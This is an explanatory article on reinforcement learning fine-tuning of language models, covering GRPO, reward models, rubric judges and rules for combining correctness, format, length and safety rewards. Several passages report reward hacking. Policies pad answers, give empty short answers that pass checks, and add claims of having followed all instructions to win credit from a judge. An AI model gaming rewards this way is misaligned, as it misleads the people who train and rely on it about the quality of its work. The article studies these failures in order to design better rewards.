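# Multi-part rewards, length penalties and verbosity in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

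## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning and its reward signal

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually want more than one thing from an answer, so the reward often has several parts, such as correctness, adherence to the prompt's instructions, format and length. How developers score these parts and add them up affects how the trained model behaves, including how much it writes.

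Two training stages usually come before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it, over trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, and that the resulting model continues text well but is not suited to following requests. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to curated pairs of prompts and good responses. Unlike these two stages, which need text to imitate, reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own output.

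### The training loop

The language model under training is the policy, and one response sampled from it is a rollout. Many recent studies use an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One pass through it runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample a group of rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
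3. Score every rollout.
4. Compare each score with the average of its group.
5. Adjust the policy so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable.

The comparison yields the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

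Suppose four rollouts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045, so the standard deviation is about 0.21. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training pushes the policy towards the best rollout and away from the worst, and the two middle rollouts have no effect, even if 0.6 is a good score. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. When a reward has several parts, this also affects how much each part counts. If all four scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the scores give training no direction.

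In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a response has three good paragraphs and one bad one, training makes all four more likely or all four less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, which assigns credit more precisely but requires a model that can score steps.

The group average replaces a more expensive component. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward that a response should expect. GRPO gets its baseline from the other rollouts and saves that memory and computation. From the older algorithm it keeps a limit on step size. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Leaving aside averaging over tokens and rollouts, GRPO maximises

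$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, then once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by 20 per cent, raising it further does not increase the objective. The original experiment drew questions from a pool of about 144,000 and sampled 64 rollouts for each. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

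A further term usually holds the policy near its starting point. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

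where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. A change in behaviour pays only if it brings in more reward than it costs in divergence. The purpose, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is to prevent over-optimisation, in which the model learns so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops. Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward itself. GRPO puts it in the training loss, so that the advantages depend on the reward alone.

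The weight $\beta$ varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Even a strong penalty is a crude safeguard, because it depends only on how far the probabilities move and so penalizes a useful change as much as a harmful one of the same size.

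### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning can use any procedure that assigns a number to a response as its reward signal. The main ones in current use are learned reward models, programmatic verifiers and language-model judges with rubrics.

To build a learned reward model, developers ask people to choose between two responses to the same prompt, then train a model to score the preferred response higher. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, where $r_a$ and $r_b are the responses' scores. A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. This method can reward qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, but it also rewards whatever else swayed the raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,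 2026) names an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, and length is another such feature. Some developers replace the human raters with a language model, which is cheaper, but the reward then misses what that model misses.

Programmatic verifiers are programs that check a response, for example by comparing its final answer with the known solution, running a test suite or counting words. These checks need little compute and give the same result every time, but they are narrow. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) observes that such rewards cover exact answers and adherence to syntax or format, and leave out qualities such as style and relevance to the topic. Even in mathematics, a program that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

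A language-model judge with a rubric falls between these two. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and the last, its reward is 0.7. This makes reinforcement learning possible on medical or scientific questions that have no answer key, but the judge's mistakes affect the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On science prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, agreed with the panel on 75.8 per cent of criterion decisions; in 19.8 per cent it gave credit that the panel withheld. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1 per cent. Undeserved credit is probably the more damaging error, because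 a policy can learn to obtain it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports, drawing on several reliability studies, that single judges are sensitive to the position and length of a response and vary between runs.

A reliable test of correctness does not determine how much weight correctness should have in the reward, or whether style, consistency and length should also be rewarded. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and coding, where checking is easiest.

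### One score or several

A conventional reward model, or a judge that rates overall quality, combines all of this into one number. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) list three complaints in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics: the number merges different qualities into one signal, it cannot represent a request with many constraints, and a policy can exploit whatever it fails to cover. *QUBRIC* (2026) adds that such a score is of limited help in diagnosis. A reward of 0.6 might belong to a correct answer in the wrong format or to a wrong answer in the right format, and a developer watching the average during training cannot tell which is becoming common.

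Scoring each part of the reward separately reveals declines that the total can hide. In the training runs that *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) examines, the total rubric reward kept rising while the reward for conciseness criteria steadily declined.

They also let developers add or reweight an aspect without retraining a reward model. In the checklist experiments, for example, each prompt had its own list of yes/no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. Early training sometimes produced high-level overviews of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every list, with the full weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic material, and suit its context.

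Splitting the reward further makes it possible to check some requirements with code, which takes little compute. Language models are poor at judging, for example, whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, but a line of code can check this. The same study therefore generated a program for any requirement that code could verify exactly, and averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score, which was the mean of 25 samples. The averaging is an odd choice, because a response that gets 0 from the program and 80 from the judge still receives 40 points for a requirement it has failed. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter design that uses either a program or a judge for each criterion, depending on the type of criterion.

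There is some evidence that the splitting itself helps. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared training on checklist scores with training on an overall score from the same judge, using a nearly identical prompt and 25 samples in both cases. The starting model scored 78.1 on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions. Training on checklist scores raised this to 84.1, while training on the overall score lowered it to 76.1. Dedicated reward models did much better than the judge's overall score. One reached 83.5 on InFoBench, and another beat the checklist method by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Only the checklist method improved results on all five benchmarks, which is evidence of consistency more than of peak performance. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses,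 so the result may not carry over unchanged to GRPO.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states that the optimiser receives no separate gradient for each criterion. The criterion scores go into a weighted sum, and GRPO computes its advantage from that sum. Two rollouts that both total 0.7, one through accuracy and the other through format, get the same advantage. Scoring the criteria separately can still improve the measurement, because judge errors that are partly independent across criteria tend to average out, though errors in the same direction remain.

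Chen and colleagues go further and argue that rubrics are theoretically superior to a scalar reward. As part of their case, they prove that for any finite fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set completely fails to capture. As they state it, this result counts against a fixed rubric at least as much as against a single score.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Every reward described so far is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in during training for the quality developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how the two can come apart. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total of the true reward under a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for that of the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

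$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Going from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. They define reward hacking as the poor performance on the true reward that results from optimising an imperfect proxy.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2. Wrong weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy rewards each equally, it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5)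 above the kitchen alone (3). If the kitchen were worth 2, equal rewards would be harmless. A composite reward for a language model can have either flaw, and its form doesn't show whether the omitted or underweighted part is large enough to matter.

Across all stochastic policies, which choose actions with some randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Language models sample their responses, so almost any practical reward for them is likely to be hackable in this sense. But hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative.

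*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes defining reward hacking by its outcome, as occurring when the policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. That would exclude a run in which quality improves, peaks and then declines without falling below its starting level. Language model researchers often use the term more broadly, for any training in which the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls.

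Two forms of reward hacking concern length. Verbosity is added length that raises the reward without improving the answer. Consistent with this pattern, Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the mere presence of content were associated with longer, more claim-dense responses and with lower ratings from judges who did not have the rubric. Empty brevity is a short response that passes the checks but leaves the request unanswered. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, a model met a requirement for exactly five numbers by writing only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full credit.

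## Turning instruction adherence into separate rewards

Suppose a user asks a model to explain why the Moon has phases, in exactly three bullet points, using the word "orbit" at least twice, and in language suited to a ten-year-old. The prompt contains one request and three constraints. Suppose the policy answers:

- The Moon travels around us on a path called an orbit.
- As it moves along its orbit, Earth's shadow covers part of it.
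- That is why we see a thin Moon on some nights and a full Moon on others.

This response meets all three constraints, but its explanation is wrong. Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, while the phases change because we see more or less of the Moon's sunlit half. A judge that gives an overall rating from 1 to 10 might give this response an 8 if it misses the error and a 3 if it detects it.

Scoring the parts separately is older than the current methods. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, applied it to Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent. They wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice, and asked raters to try to make the model break one particular rule and then report whether it had. They trained a reward model on these reports to predict whether a response broke a given rule, and used it in reinforcement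 learning alongside reward models for general preference. Raters who tried to make the finished model break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued for separate scoring of long texts, where one score for the whole response is a sparse signal and people struggle to compare two responses that each have several different faults. It proposed feedback on where an error occurs and what kind of error it is. Both projects relied on human raters for the detailed judgements, whereas more recent methods mostly use programs and language models.

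### Constraint checks and format rewards

A short program can check two of the constraints in the Moon prompt by counting bullet points and occurrences of "orbit". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint that code can verify, including word counts, forbidden words, capitalisation and valid JSON. IFEval was meant as a test, but the same programs can supply a training reward. The Moon response would get full marks from them, because no program checks the explanation or whether it suits a child.

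Programs can also misjudge formatting. If a prompt asks for an email ending in a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a text comparison fails it because of the asterisks used for bold. Zhou and colleagues added a loose score to deal with this. The program tries every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any of the eight versions passes. This raised the share of GPT-4's responses judged fully compliant from 76.9 to 79.3 per cent. But the loose score can also excuse real failures, since deleting the first line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. If it were used as a reward, training would not discourage a policy from breaking instructions in its opening line.

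In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) turned such checks into a training method. They took requests from an existing dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, using a table of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a new training set with 29 more types. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of the constraints it meets. To test whether the policy generalized to new constraints, they wrote another 58 types not used in training and built a 300-prompt benchmark, IFBench, from them.

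Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO in this way raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The gain on unseen constraints was large, but the model still scored less than half as high on them as on familiar types. Policies trained on five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained on up to three, even though the test prompts contain no more than three. Policies trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits outside it. In a separate comparison with the same prompts and checks, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and direct preference optimisation 79.7, but their IFBench scores were close, at 30.6 and 29.3.

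A format reward uses the same kind of check to enforce a format that the developer, rather than the user, wants in every response. Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, with a template that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A format reward for that template could give 1 to a response with both pairs in the right order and 0 to any other, whether or not the answer is correct. Developers want a fixed format partly because another program has to find the answer before it can mark it. For example, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) test models on multiple-choice questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, they look for a boxed letter and send the response to GPT-4o if they cannot find one.

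### Checklists and rubrics

Checking the explanation and its tone requires a judge with criteria to apply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* needs no reference answer. Four models of different sizes answer the prompt, and a larger model lists the ways their answers could fail. Checklists that a model wrote from the prompt alone more often combined several requirements in one item, and policies trained on them did worse on two of the three benchmarks used for the comparison.

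With $k$ criteria, weights $w_j$ and a judgement $c_j$ that is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 no matter how many criteria a prompt has. Criteria can also be scored on several levels instead of yes/no. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that yes/no items are easy to add up but coarse, and that descriptions of several performance levels are a middle ground between yes/no items and free-text critiques.

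Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A rubric for the Moon prompt with these weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Can code check it? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the phases correctly | 1.0 | No | No |
| Has exactly three bullet points | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses "orbit" at least twice | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
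| Suits a ten-year-old | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids blaming Earth's shadow (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | No |

The response earns 2.1 of 4.0 points, a reward of 0.525. Without the pitfall, it would have earned 2.1 of 3.1, or about 0.68. The pitfall and the first criterion penalise the same mistake, and overlapping criteria like these can give an error more weight than intended.

The pitfall in this rubric is worded as something to avoid, so a response that avoids it earns the points. A developer can instead describe the fault and subtract points when it occurs. The divisor should then include only the positive weights. If it also included the negative weight, a perfect response to the Moon prompt would score 3.1 / 2.2, or 1.41. With the right divisor, the example scores (2.1 − 0.9) / 3.1, or about 0.39, and the worst possible response scores −0.29. For a single prompt, the two versions differ only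 by a constant and a scale factor, and GRPO removes both when it compares rollouts. The advantages are therefore the same unless the developer sets negative rewards to zero or adds other rewards before this comparison.

The sign of a criterion's weight has to match its wording. In one example rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a pitfall with a weight of −1 is worded as a requirement that the answer not make a certain false assumption about solubility. If a judge marks a correct answer as meeting this requirement, the negative weight takes a point away. The training runs used positive wording and a weight of 0.9, which avoided this problem.

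### Costs, errors and blind spots

An example from the checklist study shows how differently these scorers can behave. The task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response was correct and the other was a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and stray symbols. The judge that gives an overall score and the verification program both gave each response 100 out of 100. With a checklist, the same judge gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0. Skywork, a learned reward model, also separated them, with scores of 25.5 and 0. But when the task was to write a sentence containing the word "dense", Skywork gave two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the scores don't show how often such errors occur.

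Checklist judging takes a lot of compute. With 25 scores sampled for each item, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, while training a model on the results took about three hours. Sampling five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench held up, but those on FollowBench, a benchmark with increasingly constrained prompts, became less consistent. By comparison, a program takes almost no compute to run, and a learned reward model needs only one score per response.

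Judges also disagree with people about whether a response meets a criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 when prompted as a judge and 0.728 after training on human judgements, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (0.723). The untrained judge was easier to exploit. In early runs, the policy learned to add claims that it had followed all the instructions.

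The checklist study also tested programs and a judge together and separately. A policy trained with both met every constraint in 75.3 per cent of FollowBench responses, compared with 73.8 per cent for the judge alone and 73.6 per cent for programs alone. But the advantage depended on the starting model. When training began from a base model, leaving out the programs raised the same measure from 51.7 to 55.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues also report a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

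### Evidence from training

The main studies of checklist and rubric rewards made different comparisons and support different conclusions. The checklist experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and drew their prompts from 130,000 real requests to chatbots. The researchers compared checklists with the overall judge score, the two reward models described earlier, and two other methods. Training the policy to imitate a larger model's answers lowered its InFoBench score by 4.6 points. Having the judge rate the same four qualities for every prompt (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) raised the score by 1.9 points, compared with 6.0 for prompt-specific checklists. All the alternatives reduced the average IFEval score, which the checklists raised from 77.3 to 78.6.

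Gunjal and colleagues also found that criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of four generic ones, such as being correct and concise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Splitting a reward into aspects is evidently not enough if they are too general to catch what a particular response got wrong.

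Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with using a judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the version that achieved these gains, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. The weighted sum of separate scores did less well, and they call fixed weights potentially brittle. The results are therefore good evidence for giving the judge specific criteria, but much weaker evidence for scoring each criterion separately.

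Some of the gain also comes from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two effects:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

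A rubric improves the result both with and without a reference answer, but a reference answer alone helps almost as much as a rubric alone. In related tests, removing the importance labels or the pitfalls did not lower the score. The full rubric and the version without pitfalls both scored 37.2 per cent, and the version without labels scored 38.8. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9. One weakness of the main comparison is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that it often gives undeserved credit. The GPQA result depends less on the judge because the test has fixed answers.

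AdvancedIF is the largest-scale demonstration but has the least informative comparison. He et al. at Meta had experts write 1,645 test conversations and their rubrics. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick on other prompts, using one fine-tuned model to write the rubrics and another to judge the responses. The share of test responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent. The score on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, and the IFEval score barely changed. The study compares the trained policy only with the model it started from, so it shows that rubric training works on a large model, but a policy trained on overall ratings might also have improved.

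### All-or-nothing and partial credit

The rubric formula gives partial credit, so a response that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria gets 0.9. He et al. instead gave a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 for anything less. The two methods can produce quite different scores, even for good models. On IFEval, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of individual instructions but satisfied all the instructions in only 76.9 per cent of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8 and 43.1 per cent.

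The argument for the strict version is that a user who asks for ten things wants all ten. With partial credit, a policy can collect most of the reward while always failing the hardest constraint. However, strict rewards are often zero. If a policy meets each of ten criteria with probability 0.8, independently, it meets all ten about 11 per cent of the time, and a group of eight rollouts has a 40 per cent chance of containing no successes. When none succeeds, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whereas partial credit would almost always give at least some rollouts different scores.

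Sampling a larger group of responses to each prompt helps. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models' success rates on IFEval rose by more than 20 per cent when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. Models can often produce the fully correct responses that a strict reward needs, but finding them takes more sampling.

In the AdvancedIF experiments, the strict reward led to a final score of 58.1 and partial credit to 53.6. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, which favours a policy trained on that rule. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, with 64.4 against 56.4, but on complex single-turn prompts it scored 49.8, well below the untrained model's 60.7. He and colleagues suggest that the strict reward makes the policy attend to every criterion and that partial credit adds more of the judge's errors to the reward.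 Neither explanation accounts for partial credit's higher score on carried-over instructions. For an equal mixture of the two rewards, they report an overall score of 55.7, between the other two. However, the three category scores for that run average 52.8, which would put the mixture last.

Judge errors can also count against the strict reward. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the criteria that a response meets. A perfect response to a ten-criterion prompt then averages 0.95 under partial credit, but has a 40 per cent chance of getting 0 under the strict rule. The strict rule does protect against undeserved credit when a response fails several criteria, because the judge would have to miss every failure. But if the response fails only one, a single mistake by the judge changes the reward from 0 to 1.

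## Combining several rewards into one score

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, so a developer who scores correctness, format and length separately has to choose a rule for combining them. Different rules can turn the same scores into very different training signals. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics question, and a program marks each one 1 or 0 for being correct, following the required format and staying within a length limit:

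| Answer | Correct | Formatted | Within length | Sum | Sum with correctness doubled | Product or minimum | Gated on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Weighted sums

The most common rule, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, is a weighted sum. This is the rubric formula without the division by the total weight, with $s_j$ as the score on aspect $j$:

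$$r = \sum_j w_j s_j.$$

With equal weights, the wrong answer C ties with the two correct ones. The advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, so training encourages C as strongly as it encourages A and B.

Doubling the weight on correctness changes the scores to 3, 3, 2 and 0. C's score now equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero, while A and B get +0.82. But this depends on the other answers in the group. In a group of A, C and two copies of D, the scores are 3, 2, 0 and 0, the mean is 1.25, and training encourages C again. Even with the doubled weight, C ties with a correct answer that fails both other checks, since each scores 2. To rank every correct answer above every wrong one, correctness needs more weight than all the other aspects combined.

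The main weakness of a sum is that a high score on an easy aspect can offset failure on an important one. A policy may learn to format its answers long before it learns to solve harder problems. With equal weights, a change that raises format compliance by 10 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 8 points increases the average reward by 0.02. With twice the weight on correctness, that change would lower the reward, but losing 4 points of accuracy for the same improvement in format would still raise it.

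Summing the rewards has the advantage of giving partial credit when the task is hard, so the policy can learn the format while it still gets the problem wrong.

### Products, minimums and gates

A developer who doesn't want strengths to make up for weaknesses can multiply the scores or take the lowest:

$$r = \prod_j s_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = \min_j s_j.$$

When every score is 0 or 1, these rules are identical and give all-or-nothing credit. All four answers in the example get zero, so they provide no training signal for GRPO, even though two are correct.

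The product and the minimum can differ when scores fall between 0 and 1. A response that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.405, and one that scores 0.5 on all three aspects has a product of 0.125. Both have a minimum of 0.5, because the minimum rises only when the weakest aspect improves.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is the minimum of three binary scores, for format, length and diversity. A response that fails on any of them gets 0, and one that passes all three gets the full reward, however well or badly it plays its role.

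Gating applies the strict treatment to one aspect only. If $s_c$, $s_f$ and $s_l$ are the scores for correctness, format and length, a gate on correctness with threshold $\tau$ gives

$$r = \mathbf{1}[s_c \ge \tau]\,(s_c + s_f + s_l),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the response reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The four answers now score 2, 2, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. This ordering seems the most sensible of the four in the table, but it has a cost. The gate treats C no better than D, and a group with no correct answers gives the policy no reason to improve its format. A developer can also gate a single term, for example by paying a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct.

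Gating prevents a response from making up for a wrong answer with other rewards, but a policy can still trade accuracy for those rewards across responses. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and half of the correct ones meet each of the other two requirements. The average reward is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.00. If accuracy drops to 48 per cent while format compliance among correct answers rises to 70 per cent, the average reward increases to 0.48 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.5), or about 1.06.

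Products and gates also go wrong when some terms are negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point but loses 1.5 for being too long, for a total of −0.5. If the gate multiplies this total by correctness, a wrong answer of the same length gets 0 and so scores higher. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) discusses this problem in robotics. Its training method scales the reward down when the robot violates a constraint, so a violation would also shrink the penalties for power use and abrupt changes in action. To avoid this, the method replaces each penalty with a bounded positive reward for the opposite behaviour.

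### Safety as a deduction or a veto

The same weakness of summed rewards appears, with higher stakes, in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models trained to talk to people with dementia. The policy plays a caregiver in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated patient. A judge scores how far the conversation advanced the care task (0 to 8), how well the caregiver treated the patient (0 to 8) and the patient's state at the end (0 to 4). The policy also earns points when the patient's distress or resistance falls. A separate check flags serious safety violations, such as agreeing when a patient who has already taken their pills proposes to take more.

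Two of the comparison methods, PPO and standard GRPO, add all these scores and subtract 5 for a violation. The judge's three scores can contribute up to 20 points, and reductions in distress and resistance can contribute up to 6 more over a conversation. An unsafe conversation that earns 18 points before the penalty therefore ends with 13, which is higher than a safe one that earns 12. Some unsafe behaviour may also help the policy earn points, since a patient who gets what they want may well become calmer.

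The method that Song and colleagues propose, T²-GRPO, uses a veto instead. A safe conversation keeps the advantage it earned from the other rewards. An unsafe one loses that advantage and gets −16 at every turn:

$$A_{i,t} = \mathbf{1}[c_i = 0]\,A^{\text{perf}}_{i,t} - 16\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ contains a violation and $A^{\text{perf}}_{i,t}$ is the advantage from the other rewards at turn $t$. That advantage is the sum of five ranks between −1 and 1, so it cannot fall below −5, and every unsafe conversation ends up below every safe one. The veto also works when every conversation in a group is unsafe. A gate applied to the reward would give them all the same score and an advantage of zero, whereas the veto pushes the policy away from all of them.

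In tests on 200 new scenarios, standard GRPO had a violation rate of 11.5 per cent. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, had a rate of 7.6 per cent. Adding only the veto to GDPO lowered this to 2.8 per cent, but caregiving quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method had a violation rate of 2.1 per cent and a quality score of 0.82. Without the veto, it had the same quality score but a violation rate of 6.8 per cent, so most of the safety gain came from the veto. The experiment did not test a summed reward with a much larger deduction for violations, so some of the improvement may come from the size of the penalty rather than its form.

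The violation rates also depend on the judge, which was Claude Opus 4.7 for the figures above. In another check, two other models assessed 2,000 conversations from the final policy and disagreed on 2.4 per cent of them, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87. Both numbers can be correct only if each model flagged roughly one conversation in ten, which is hard to reconcile with a violation rate of 2.1 per cent.

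### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Another approach is to set a target for an aspect and let training find the weight needed to reach it. The developer maximises one reward, $R$, while keeping the average of some cost, $C$, at or below a limit $d$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns this into a single objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d).$$

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this adjustment for systems whose reward combines engagement, emotional alignment and safety. In robotics, *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by setting the main reward to zero and expressing every goal as a constraint with its own multiplier, so no one has to choose the weights by hand.

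In the four-answer example, suppose a developer wants correct answers and requires 80 per cent of all answers to stay within the length limit. Leaving format aside, each answer's reward is its correctness score plus $\lambda$ times its length score. Only B and C are within the limit, so compliance is 50 per cent. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and each step adds half of the shortfall, $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 per step for as long as compliance stays at 50 per cent. After seven such steps it reaches 1.05, and the wrong but short answer C outranks the correct but long answer A. At each step the policy is still training on a weighted sum, so the same trade-offs can occur. The developer has chosen a target instead of a weight, and a badly chosen target can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight.

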